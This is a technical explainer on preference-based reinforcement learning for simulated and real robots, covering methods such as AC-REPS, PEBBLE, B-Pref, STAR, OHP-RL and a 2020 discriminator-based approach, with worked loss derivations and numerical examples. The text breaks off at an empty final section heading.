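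The acrobot is a pendulum with two links and a motor only at the joint between them, and the agent has to raise its tip above a line. The team ran only the linear program here, for lack of time. The baseline was every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz that does not fit a utility function. It assumes that an unknown subset of the actions in states common to both trajectories caused the outcome, and uses this assumption to estimate how likely each action is to be better than another. After 15 iterations, AC-REPS had a median return of −211.3 against −385.2 for EPMC. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the AC-REPS agent needed roughly 170 fewer steps to reach the goal. Wirth suspects that part of this gain came from the Gaussian-process policy. The experimenters had also ensured that every run obtained an informative comparison within the first three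 iterations, because a random policy rarely reaches the goal.

Wirth and colleagues inferred that methods may not need elaborate exploration criteria if they control the policy's randomness well. The dissertation's grid-world results qualify this, because a bonus for states with uncertain utility sped up learning and prevented some runs from settling on poor policies. Among the criteria for choosing which pair to compare, selecting the pair expected to change the estimated distribution of utilities the most worked best overall, while learning sometimes got stuck under criteria based only on expected improvement.

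### Noise, features and scale

Wirth also tested evaluators who make mistakes. On the pendulum task, AC-REPS still converged under heavy noise, though it needed many more comparisons. On the bicycle task, where evaluators were more likely to err when returns were close, AC-REPS beat Programming by Feedback in the median but had more runs that failed to converge. Wirth attributes this to random exploration, which produces similar trajectories that evaluators find harder to tell apart. If so, the small policy updates that keep learning stable also make the comparisons less reliable.

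These tests of AC-REPS all used simulated evaluators, which chose by total reward, as the partial-return model assumes. If people judge by something closer to regret, as Knox and colleagues found, the fitted utility would represent something other than reward. The experimenters also tuned $\varepsilon$ and some settings of the utility model by hand on the test tasks. With real evaluators, every tuning run would require more comparisons, so the small numbers of comparisons reported understate the human effort.

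The features are a harder limit. The pendulum's state consists of an angle and a velocity, yet its utility had 700 features. About 40 comparisons cannot determine 700 separate weights, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the features and on the prior or the limits on the weights. A robot with dozens of joints would need far more features to cover its states as densely. Even for the pendulum, each iteration took 1 to 30 minutes, mostly because of the Gaussian process. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, deep neural networks overcome the scaling problem of feature-based methods but require many more comparisons.

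## PEBBLE and its predecessor: training on a reward model that keeps changing

A deep reward model needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons. People supply these gradually while the agent learns, so the reward model changes throughout training. AC-REPS could solve for a new linear critic whenever its utility changed, but a deep critic learns in many small steps, so its estimates always partly reflect outdated reward models.

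### A deep reward model trained alongside the policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in the environment and trained on the rewards a reward model predicted. People compared pairs of one- to two-second segments from the resulting trajectories. The reward model trained on their answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy then used the latest version of the reward model. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the team discarded the pair. The 2020 robot-learning method in the next section also builds on this loop.

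The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The predicted reward was the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the team drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

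Evaluators sometimes make mistakes even when one segment is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(d)$ to $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in predicted returns. Suppose $d=5$ and the evaluator picks the segment with the lower predicted return. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to $d$ has a magnitude of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, so this answer has a large effect on the reward model. Under the modified loss the magnitude is only 0.11, because a mistake is now the more likely explanation.

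For Atari games, the team trained the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C). It runs 16 copies of the game, takes five steps in each, and estimates advantages from the five predicted rewards and the critic's value for the state that follows them. For simulated robots, the team used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, much like the bound in AC-REPS. Both objectives included an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, except for one robot task, which used 0.001. This bonus was the only TRPO setting the team adjusted. TRPO normally relies on small steps to preserve exploration, which may not be enough when the reward changes, because a policy that has become almost deterministic under one reward model rarely tries the actions a later model would score highly.

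Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and its scale is arbitrary too. The team therefore shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari. The scale matters because the entropy bonus has a fixed weight, so larger rewards would make the policy greedier. The team also removed variable-length episodes, since when an episode ends can reveal the task. As a side effect, this prevented a problem that Knox and colleagues later described, in which adding a constant to the reward changes the best policy.

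The robot experiments covered eight tasks, such as hopping, swimming and reaching. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward on all eight. With 1,400 labels from a simulated evaluator, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where they worked better. For that task, people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

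Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human labels, the agent did not get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the standard agent because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Each human result comes from a single run. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

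### Why on-policy learning suits a moving reward

Christiano and colleagues found that freezing the reward model early works badly, even though it keeps the reward fixed. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that those comparisons did not cover. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model therefore has to keep learning from the agent's current behaviour, and the method that trains the policy has to handle a changing reward.

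Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because earlier work had used them successfully with changing rewards. A2C and TRPO, the two they used, are on-policy and discard their data after each update, so nearly all the rewards in a batch come from a recent reward model. Only the critic carries anything over from earlier rewards. In A2C, the critic's value for the state five steps ahead enters the advantage with a weight of $0.99^5\approx 0.95$, so an outdated critic can still bias the actor's updates. But new returns keep correcting the critic, and the team requested labels less often as training went on, which slowed the changes in the reward.

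The drawback is that training needs a lot of data. Each Atari run took 50 million time steps, and the agent used each step only briefly before discarding it. Human answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so human feedback was not the main bottleneck in these experiments. Discarding data is a much bigger problem on a real robot, where every step takes time and wears out hardware.

### The soft actor-critic losses

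Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argued that an agent which learns slowly from its experience also makes poor use of human feedback. They replaced the on-policy methods with soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC stores every transition in a replay buffer $\mathcal B$ and trains on random samples from it. Its critic $Q_\phi$ minimises

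$$L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\big(Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\big),$$

where the algorithm draws $a'$ from the current policy. The temperature $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, which earlier formulas called $\lambda$. Averaged over the policy's actions, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ is $\alpha$ times the entropy, so the critic estimates future reward plus future entropy. The weights $\bar\phi$ are a slow-moving average of $\phi$, which keeps the target from shifting with every step. As in AC-REPS, the critic can learn from old transitions without importance weights.

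The actor minimises

$$L_{\text{actor}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q_\phi(s,a)\big].$$

For a single state, this is the entropy-regularised objective from the first section with its sign reversed, so minimising it moves the policy towards the softmax over action values. A Gaussian policy can only approximate this distribution. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating exact versions of the two steps converges to the best policy in the chosen family when the number of actions is finite, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. A proof for Dual-Feedback Actor, a later method, links a loss on preferences to the SAC objective.

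SAC also uses the critic differently from REINFORCE or A2C. It computes the action as a function $a=f_\theta(\epsilon;s)$ of the state and random noise $\epsilon$, so the gradient can pass through $Q_\phi$ to the action and then to the actor's weights. The actor therefore learns in which direction to change the action, whereas in A2C it learns whether an action it tried was better than average.

The actor's loss doesn't include the reward. A comparison changes the reward model, which changes the critic's targets, and the actor learns only from the critic. Both the reward model and the critic can introduce errors, and an actor that follows the critic's gradient will tend to find actions whose value the critic overestimates. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates.

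### Relabelling a stored transition

Suppose a walking robot lunges forward. The buffer stores the state $s$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$, and the reward of 0.8 that the reward model gave at the time. Let the critic value the next action at 4.9, let its log-probability be −1, and let $\alpha=0.1$. The value of continuing is then $4.9+0.1=5.0$, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is

$$y_{\text{old}}=0.8+0.99\times 5.0=5.75.$$

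People then watch several clips in which such lunges end in a fall. After training on their answers, the reward model gives the same transition a reward of −0.2, so the target should be

$$y_{\text{new}}=-0.2+0.99\times 5.0=4.75.$$

But the buffer still contains the old reward, so each sample of this transition pulls the critic towards 5.75. New experience corrects this only slowly. If three quarters of the stored lunges have the old reward and one quarter the new one, the squared loss is smallest at $0.75\times5.75+0.25\times4.75=5.5$, which is correct under neither reward model.

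PEBBLE solves this by using the new reward model to relabel every reward in the buffer after each round of feedback, just as AC-REPS relabelled its transitions with each new utility. PEBBLE's locomotion experiments had a round every 20,000 steps. On the simpler robots, the largest budget of 1,400 comparisons was split into ten rounds of 140, so the reward changed abruptly ten times during training.

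Relabelling corrects the reward in the target at once. The rest of the target, 4.95 in this example, takes longer to correct because it comes from a critic trained on the old reward. As an extreme example, suppose the robot repeats the lunge forever and the state never changes. Ignoring entropy, its value was $0.8/(1-0.99)=80$ under the old reward model and is $-0.2/(1-0.99)=-20$ under the new one. The first target after relabelling is $-0.2+0.99\times80=79$, which closes only 1% of the gap. Closing half of it takes about 69 full rounds of such updates. Without relabelling, the critic would converge to the wrong value.

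### Entropy of states, actions and answers

PEBBLE uses entropy for three separate purposes. Before asking for any comparisons, it trains the agent for 10,000 steps to visit as wide a range of states as possible. A robot with random weights mostly twitches on the spot, and people would struggle to say which of two such clips is better. The reward during this phase is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

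where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the states in the buffer. A state whose neighbour is 2 units away earns 0.69, and one whose neighbour is 0.5 units away earns −0.69. Neighbours are far apart where the agent has rarely been, so maximising this reward raises the entropy of the distribution over visited states. After the first comparisons, PEBBLE relabels these transitions too and trains the policy on them.

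The policy's entropy is the $\alpha$ term in the SAC losses and concerns the spread of actions within one state. Its weight has to suit the scale of the learned reward. PEBBLE bounds the output of each reward network between −1 and 1. Haarnoja and colleagues also found a way to adjust $\alpha$ automatically, by minimising

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha\bar{\mathcal H}\big],$$

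where $\bar{\mathcal H}$ is a target entropy. The derivative is the policy's entropy minus the target, so $\alpha$ rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is too random. AC-REPS sets its $\eta$ on the same principle, with a bound on the KL divergence in place of the target entropy.

Finally, PEBBLE chooses which segments to show people by drawing a large batch of pairs and selecting those whose predicted answers have the highest entropy. The entropy is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ if the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of winning, and 0.20 if it gives one of them 95%. This differs from the disagreement criterion of Christiano and colleagues. If all three networks in an ensemble predict 50%, the entropy is at its maximum but there is no disagreement, and the two segments may be equally good. Some of PEBBLE's successors have questioned whether uncertainty is the right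 criterion. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), QPA instead selects queries that match the current policy, because queries that look informative may do little for policy learning.

### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee, Smith and Abbeel compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. A scripted teacher preferred whichever segment had the higher true reward. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or a window, PEBBLE again matched SAC and beat Preference PPO. The comparison budgets were much larger there, at 2,500 to 10,000 for four tasks and 25,000 or 50,000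 for the other two. All results are averages over ten runs.

To separate the effects of the two main ideas, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and pre-training made learning faster and improved final performance. Choosing queries by entropy or disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on this task but made no difference on two simpler locomotion tasks. Comparing longer segments was more useful than comparing single steps, as Christiano and colleagues had found.

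The researchers then acted as teachers themselves, using 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The 2017 method had used 900 comparisons for the backflip, but the simulators and procedures differed, so the 18-fold reduction is only a rough indication of progress. In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the agent learned to walk on both legs.

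### Teachers who make mistakes

The comparison between PEBBLE and Preference PPO varied the learning algorithm, the pre-training and the choice of queries together. Adding pre-training improved Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by giving both methods pre-training and the same disagreement criterion for queries, and by tuning their settings separately for each task. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, with the largest gains on robot manipulation, so much of its advantage comes from off-policy learning with relabelling. This comparison may have favoured PEBBLE, because the PPO agents had an entropy bonus of zero, whereas Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the bonus in TRPO to cope with a changing reward.

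The main purpose of *B-Pref* was to replace the perfect teacher with more realistic ones. One simulated teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly when two segments are close. Others give more weight to the end of a segment, skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or declare ties. Both PEBBLE and the PPO method learned fairly efficiently from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, these teachers were more helpful than one that always picked a winner correctly. Both methods often did poorly with the two teachers that could give wrong answers.

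Ties are informative, which also helps to explain why selecting pairs by uncertainty led to higher returns than other selection methods in Lee and colleagues' experiments, even though the tie-declaring teacher judged more of those pairs equal. A tie between two segments that the reward model could not rank shows that their predicted returns should stay close together.

Lee and colleagues tried to make the reward model more robust by softening the labels, replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05, but the gain was marginal. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 paper assumes that some answers are random, which gives a different loss. In the earlier example, where the evaluator contradicts a predicted difference of 5, softening the label reduces the magnitude of the derivative only from 0.99 to 0.94, while assuming random answers reduces it to 0.11. The experiment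 is therefore weak evidence of how well the 2017 loss would handle wrong labels.

Label errors remain a weak point. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley-Terry reward models degrade once more than 10% of the labels are wrong. RIME keeps the labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and flips some that strongly disagree. This can remove labelling mistakes, but it can also reinforce the reward model's own errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such methods had performed well under uniform noise, where every label is equally likely to be flipped. People presumably make more mistakes on some kinds of behaviour than on others, and a reward model may learn these systematic mistakes as if they were preferences.

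### Correcting the reward model and the critic separately

Recent methods still use PEBBLE's basic loop. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between fitting a reward model and training a SAC policy, although a vision-language model now supplies the judgements. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) keeps the pre-training and relabelling, and adds a correction for each of the two learned quantities the actor depends on.

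The correction for the reward model addresses overconfidence. If the teacher always prefers one segment of a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, and it has no minimum at any finite value. A network that trains on 100 comparisons can satisfy them all and then go on inflating the differences. STAR softens the labels to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference $d$ is then $\sigma(d)-(1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

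$$d=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ the best difference is 2.94, and for $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 4.60.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is the same softening that brought only marginal gains in *B-Pref*, where it was meant to protect against wrong labels. STAR's scripted teacher made no mistakes, and the softening helped because there were too few labels to justify large differences. Tasks with little feedback benefited from a larger $\varepsilon$, while tasks with 1,000 or more comparisons did best with a small one, as expected if the problem is overfitting.

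The correction for the critic addresses overestimation. STAR uses TD3, an off-policy method like SAC but with a deterministic actor and no entropy term. Next to the usual critics it trains a conservative critic $Q_\xi$ whose targets use only actions that are in the buffer. It summarises their values with a soft maximum,

$$\beta\log\mathbb E\big[\exp(Q_\xi/\beta)\big],$$

where the average runs over stored data. If two stored actions have values 1 and 3, the result is 2.43 for $\beta=1$. It approaches their average, 2, as $\beta$ grows, and their maximum, 3, as $\beta$ shrinks. Bai and colleagues prove for a finite problem that taking the maximum over stored actions only gives values no higher than the true optimal ones, and equal to them once the data covers every state and action. "True" here means true under the learned reward. If the reward model overrates an action that is in the buffer,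 the conservative critic will overrate it too.

STAR then defines a reference policy $\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q_\xi(s,a))$ and uses a KL term to keep the actor close to it. The divergence between a deterministic actor and a smooth reference is infinite, but with a small, fixed amount of noise added to the actor, the only part that depends on the actor's parameters is approximately $-Q_\xi(s,\pi_\theta(s))$. The penalty then amounts to adding a multiple of the conservative value to the ordinary one in the actor's objective, which favors actions with high values under both critics.

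Bai and colleagues tested STAR on six simulated tasks with between 100 and 4,000 comparisons, and scored each method as a fraction of what SAC achieves with the true reward. STAR averaged 0.94, compared with 0.70 for MRN, the best earlier method, and 0.53 for PEBBLE. STAR also replaces SAC with TD3, so the tests that removed its corrections show their effect more clearly than these averages do. On a running task, the return was 714 with both corrections, 609 without softened labels, 580 without the policy penalty and 492 without either. On a window-opening task, removing both reduced the success rate from 65% to 10%.

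They also compared the critic's estimates on the running task with the returns the policy earned. MRN's critic overestimated the returns by 25% and STAR's by 7%. The critic predicts returns under the learned reward, but the comparison used the true reward, so these figures combine errors in the critic and the reward model. The experiments ran in simulation and used precise measurements of the robot's state instead of camera images.

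### Keeping the preferences out of the critic

Some robot tasks have a reward that is easy to define but too rare to guide learning, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The critic can then learn from this task reward, which never changes, while human preferences affect only the actor. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a real robot arm. A person watches the robot learn and takes over when it is about to do something wrong. Each intervention yields a comparison between the person's action $a^+$ and the action $a^-$ that the policy had proposed in the same state.

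The critic and the actor both train with the usual SAC losses on the task reward. The actor has an extra term,

$$\lambda_{\text{pref}}\;\mathbb E\Big[g(s)\big(\lVert\tilde a-a^+\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a^-\rVert\big)\Big],\qquad \tilde a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),$$

which moves its action towards the person's choice and away from the rejected one. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two distances can't fall below $-\lVert a^+-a^-\rVert$. It reaches this value at $a^+$, so the term gives no incentive to move ever further from the rejected action.

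The weight $g(s)$ is the output of a small network, the gate, that determines how much the preference counts in each state. Its target after an intervention is

$$\sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a^+)-Q_\phi(s,\tilde a)\big),$$

the Bradley-Terry formula with the critic's values as scores. Once the policy's own action is as good as the person's, the preference should count for less. In ordinary states the training pushes the gate towards zero. Since the task pays at most 1, two action values can differ by about 1 at most, apart from the entropy terms, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore never switches off completely in states where someone intervened. This fits the average weight of close to 0.5 that Mo and colleagues observed.

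The experiments compared OHP-RL with five other ways of learning from interventions on three tasks: pressing a bell from above, pushing a ball and moving a soft sandbag. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the robot acted without help.

| Method | Use of interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | gated preference term in the actor loss | 100 | 70 | 68 |
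| SILRI | imitation term for the actor | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| PVP* | comparisons passed through the critic | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | additional data for the critic | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| HG-DAgger | imitation only | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | critic without the task reward | 0 | 6 | 4 |

OHP-RL clearly leads on the ball task, but its two-point lead over SILRI on the sandbag task is too small to mean much. When people steered the robot back to a generally safe position instead of showing it a good next move, SILRI's success rate on the sandbag task fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Imitation depends on the person's action being right, whereas a preference only requires it to be better than the robot's.

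The task reward remained essential. When Mo and colleagues trained the actor on preferences alone, success on the bell task dropped from 100% to 34%. When they kept the reward but replaced the gate with a constant weight of 0.5, success was 76%. Even with both the reward and the gate, learning became harder as tasks grew longer, because the critic had to propagate a single final reward back through many uncertain steps.

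## A 2020 robot-learning method that averages separately over preferred and non-preferred data

In *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020) fit a reward model to comparisons, as PEBBLE does. Their actor objective averages separately over preferred and non-preferred data, whereas PEBBLE's actor loss does not distinguish winning segments from losing ones. Zhan and colleagues also trained a classifier to imitate the evaluator, so that people would have to answer far fewer questions.

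The objective closely resembles one that guided cost learning uses to learn a reward from demonstrations. Zhan and colleagues use it to train an actor instead, which changes the effect of its gradient.

### A classifier that answers for the evaluator

The method keeps the 2017 loop of Christiano and colleagues, with five-second segments. It adds a network called the discriminator, which trains on the same human answers as the reward model. Once the discriminator predicts those answers accurately enough, it takes over the comparisons, and people label only occasional new clips to keep it up to date.

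The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. Here the discriminator $Y$ looks at a single segment and outputs the probability that it is a preferred one. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D^+}\big[\log Y(\tau)\big]+\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D^-}\big[\log(1-Y(\tau))\big],$$

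where $\mathcal D^+$ contains the preferred segments and $\mathcal D^-$ the non-preferred ones. This is the usual discriminator objective, but the policy produced both kinds of segment and no generator tries to fool the network. It is an ordinary binary classifier.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) gives the best possible GAN discriminator as the density of real data divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. The same formula applies here with winners and losers in place of real and generated data. Each comparison yields one winner and one loser, so the ideal $Y(\tau)$ is the share of its comparisons that a segment like $\tau$ wins. That share depends on which segments it is compared with. Early in training, when most segments show a robot falling over, a segment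 with one clumsy step forward wins nearly every time. The same segment would lose later on, so the discriminator becomes outdated as the policy improves.

Zhan and colleagues argue that the discriminator needs few labels because its output is binary, whereas a reward function is high-dimensional. This is not very convincing, because the reward model also outputs a single number and learns from binary answers. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and the discriminator has the larger input, since it takes a whole segment instead of one state and action. The discriminator's answers also contain no information about the person beyond the labels it trained on, so they help to the extent that it generalises to new segments better than the reward model would have on its own.

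The discriminator might also correct mistakes that people make when they are tired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue among the things that make answers less reliable during a session. A classifier trained on many answers can average out random mistakes, but it will reproduce systematic ones. For example, the survey mentions an agent whose behaviour looked right only from the evaluators' camera angle. A discriminator trained on their answers would classify the same behaviour as preferred in every new clip.

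Researchers have since looked for automatic labels that do add information. *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* compares pairs of policies from different stages of adversarial imitation learning, using the agent's progress during training to decide which is better. The method outperformed its baselines on eight continuous control tasks.

### Two probabilities for one comparison

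To label a pair, Zhan and colleagues run the discriminator on each segment separately. They read $y_1=Y(\tau^1)$ as the probability that the first segment is preferred and $y_2=Y(\tau^2)$ as the probability that the second is preferred. These should sum to one, but nothing forces them to, so two good segments might score 0.9 and 0.8.

The reward model predicts a single Bradley-Terry probability $\hat p=\sigma(\hat R(\tau^1)-\hat R(\tau^2))$ and cannot match both numbers. Zhan and colleagues therefore add up the cross-entropy losses for the two readings:

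$$L=-\big[y_1\log\hat p+(1-y_1)\log(1-\hat p)\big]-\big[y_2\log(1-\hat p)+(1-y_2)\log\hat p\big].$$

Swapping the two segments leaves this loss unchanged. Collecting the terms gives $\log\hat p$ a weight of $1+y_1-y_2$ and $\log(1-\hat p)$ a weight of $1-y_1+y_2$, so the minimum is at

$$\hat p=\frac{1+y_1-y_2}{2}.$$

This is the average of $y_1$ and $1-y_2$. For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.55, which corresponds to a difference in predicted return of 0.20.

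The compromise always ranks the segments in the discriminator's order, but it compresses the differences between them. Suppose both scores are win rates against the same typical opponent, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 then correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the first segment should beat the second with odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. This implies a difference in return of 0.81, four times what the loss produces. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss gives a difference of 2.20, while the model implies 4.39. Since the actor weighs reward against an entropy bonus of fixed size, compressing the reward makes the actor more random than the discriminator's scores justify.

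The method uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for human answers. In both losses, Zhan and colleagues write $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the partial return $\hat R(\tau)$ of a recorded segment, not for a critic's action value.

### The objective with two averages

The actor's objective starts from a maximum-entropy reward, the reward model's output plus an entropy bonus as in SAC:

$$r^{\text{ME}}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\alpha H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

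Where SAC maximises the expected sum of these rewards, Zhan and colleagues maximise a difference between two averages. With $x_l=\gamma^l r^{\text{ME}}(s_l,a_l)$ for the discounted reward at step $l$, the objective is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_l\left\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^+}\big[x_l\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_l)}{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l)}\right]\right\}.$$

They describe the preferred data as shaping the loss towards desired regions and the non-preferred data as shaping it away from undesired ones. The gradient they give is

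$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^+}\Big[\sum_l\nabla x_l\Big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D^-}\Big[\frac1q\sum_i w_i\nabla x_i\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)},\quad q=\sum_i w_i.$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the exponential of an action's reward divided by the probability of that action. Guided cost learning explains where such a ratio comes from.

### The same weights in guided cost learning

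*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) is a method for a robot to infer from demonstrations what a person was trying to achieve. It assumes that the person produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability $\exp(R_\psi(\tau))/Z$, where $R_\psi$ is an unknown reward with parameters $\psi$ (the paper writes it as a cost, with the opposite sign). Trajectories therefore become exponentially less likely as their reward falls. The partition function $Z$ sums $\exp(R_\psi(\tau))$ over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities add up to one.

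Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood means maximising the average of $R_\psi$ over the demonstrations minus $\log Z$. Nobody can enumerate all trajectories of a real robot, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimate $Z$ from samples. If the samples come from a distribution $q(\tau)$, then

$$Z=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\exp(R_\psi(\tau))}{q(\tau)}=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R_\psi(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

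The division by $q$ is an importance weight. With $N$ demonstrations and $M$ samples, the objective becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}R_\psi(\tau_i)-\log\frac1M\sum_{j}w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(R_\psi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\nabla R_\psi(\tau_i)-\sum_j\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\nabla R_\psi(\tau_j).$$

The fractions in the last term are self-normalised importance weights. They sum to one, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change them. The gradient raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the samples, most of all those whose current reward is high. Fitting stops when the two averages are equal.

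A separate update moves the sampler $q$ towards trajectories with high reward and high entropy. The ideal is $q(\tau)=\exp(R_\psi(\tau))/Z$, because every weight then equals $Z$ and a single sample would give the exact answer. If the sampler misses trajectories with high reward, the estimate can have a very large variance. In an experiment where a robot had to place a dish in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time with 90 samples, while an earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler never succeeded with 100.

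Replacing demonstrations with preferred data, samples with non-preferred data and $q$ with $\pi_\theta$ turns the gradient into the form that Zhan and colleagues give. In their version, the logarithm in the objective is inside the average, the data no longer fit the importance weights, and $\theta$ now stands for the actor's parameters.

### The position of the logarithm

Suppose that three non-preferred actions have discounted rewards $x$ of 1, 0 and −1, and that the policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

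| Reward $x$ | Probability $\pi$ | Weight $w=e^x/\pi$ | Normalised weight | $\log w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 0.51 | 1.69 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The mean weight is 3.54. The logarithm of that mean is 1.26, and the mean of the logarithms is 1.17. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a mean is never smaller than the mean of the logarithms. The same two quantities occur in variational inference, which approximates complicated probability distributions with simpler ones. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) explains that both are lower bounds on a log-likelihood in that setting, and that the logarithm of the mean is the tighter bound. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) explains that this is because an average of several weights is more concentrated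 around the true value than a single weight.

The values 1.26 and 1.17 are close, but their derivatives differ. The derivative of the mean of the logarithms with respect to any one action's reward is one third. For the logarithm of the mean, it is 0.51, 0.31 or 0.17, depending on the action, which are the normalised weights from the table. Zhan and colleagues' gradient contains these weights, so it belongs to an objective with the logarithm outside the average. But their objective has the logarithm inside the average, where it cancels with the exponential.

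The example also shows that the estimate can be wrong when the data do not come from the distribution in the denominator. The true partition function is $e^1+e^0+e^{-1}=4.09$. If the samples come from the policy, about five in ten are the first action, three the second and two the third, and the average weight is 4.09. If the non-preferred set contains each action equally often, the average is 3.54. Losing segments are not a representative sample of the policy's actions, because its better actions tend to win and end up in the preferred set.

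Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated $Z$ more carefully. Their samples came from several successive controllers, so they computed the importance weights by dividing by the average of the controllers' densities. They also added the demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the optimiser can raise a demonstration's reward indefinitely without affecting the estimate of $Z$. They often saw this happen with small batches. When they left out the importance weights, the method failed to recover good cost functions.

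### What the formulas do to an actor

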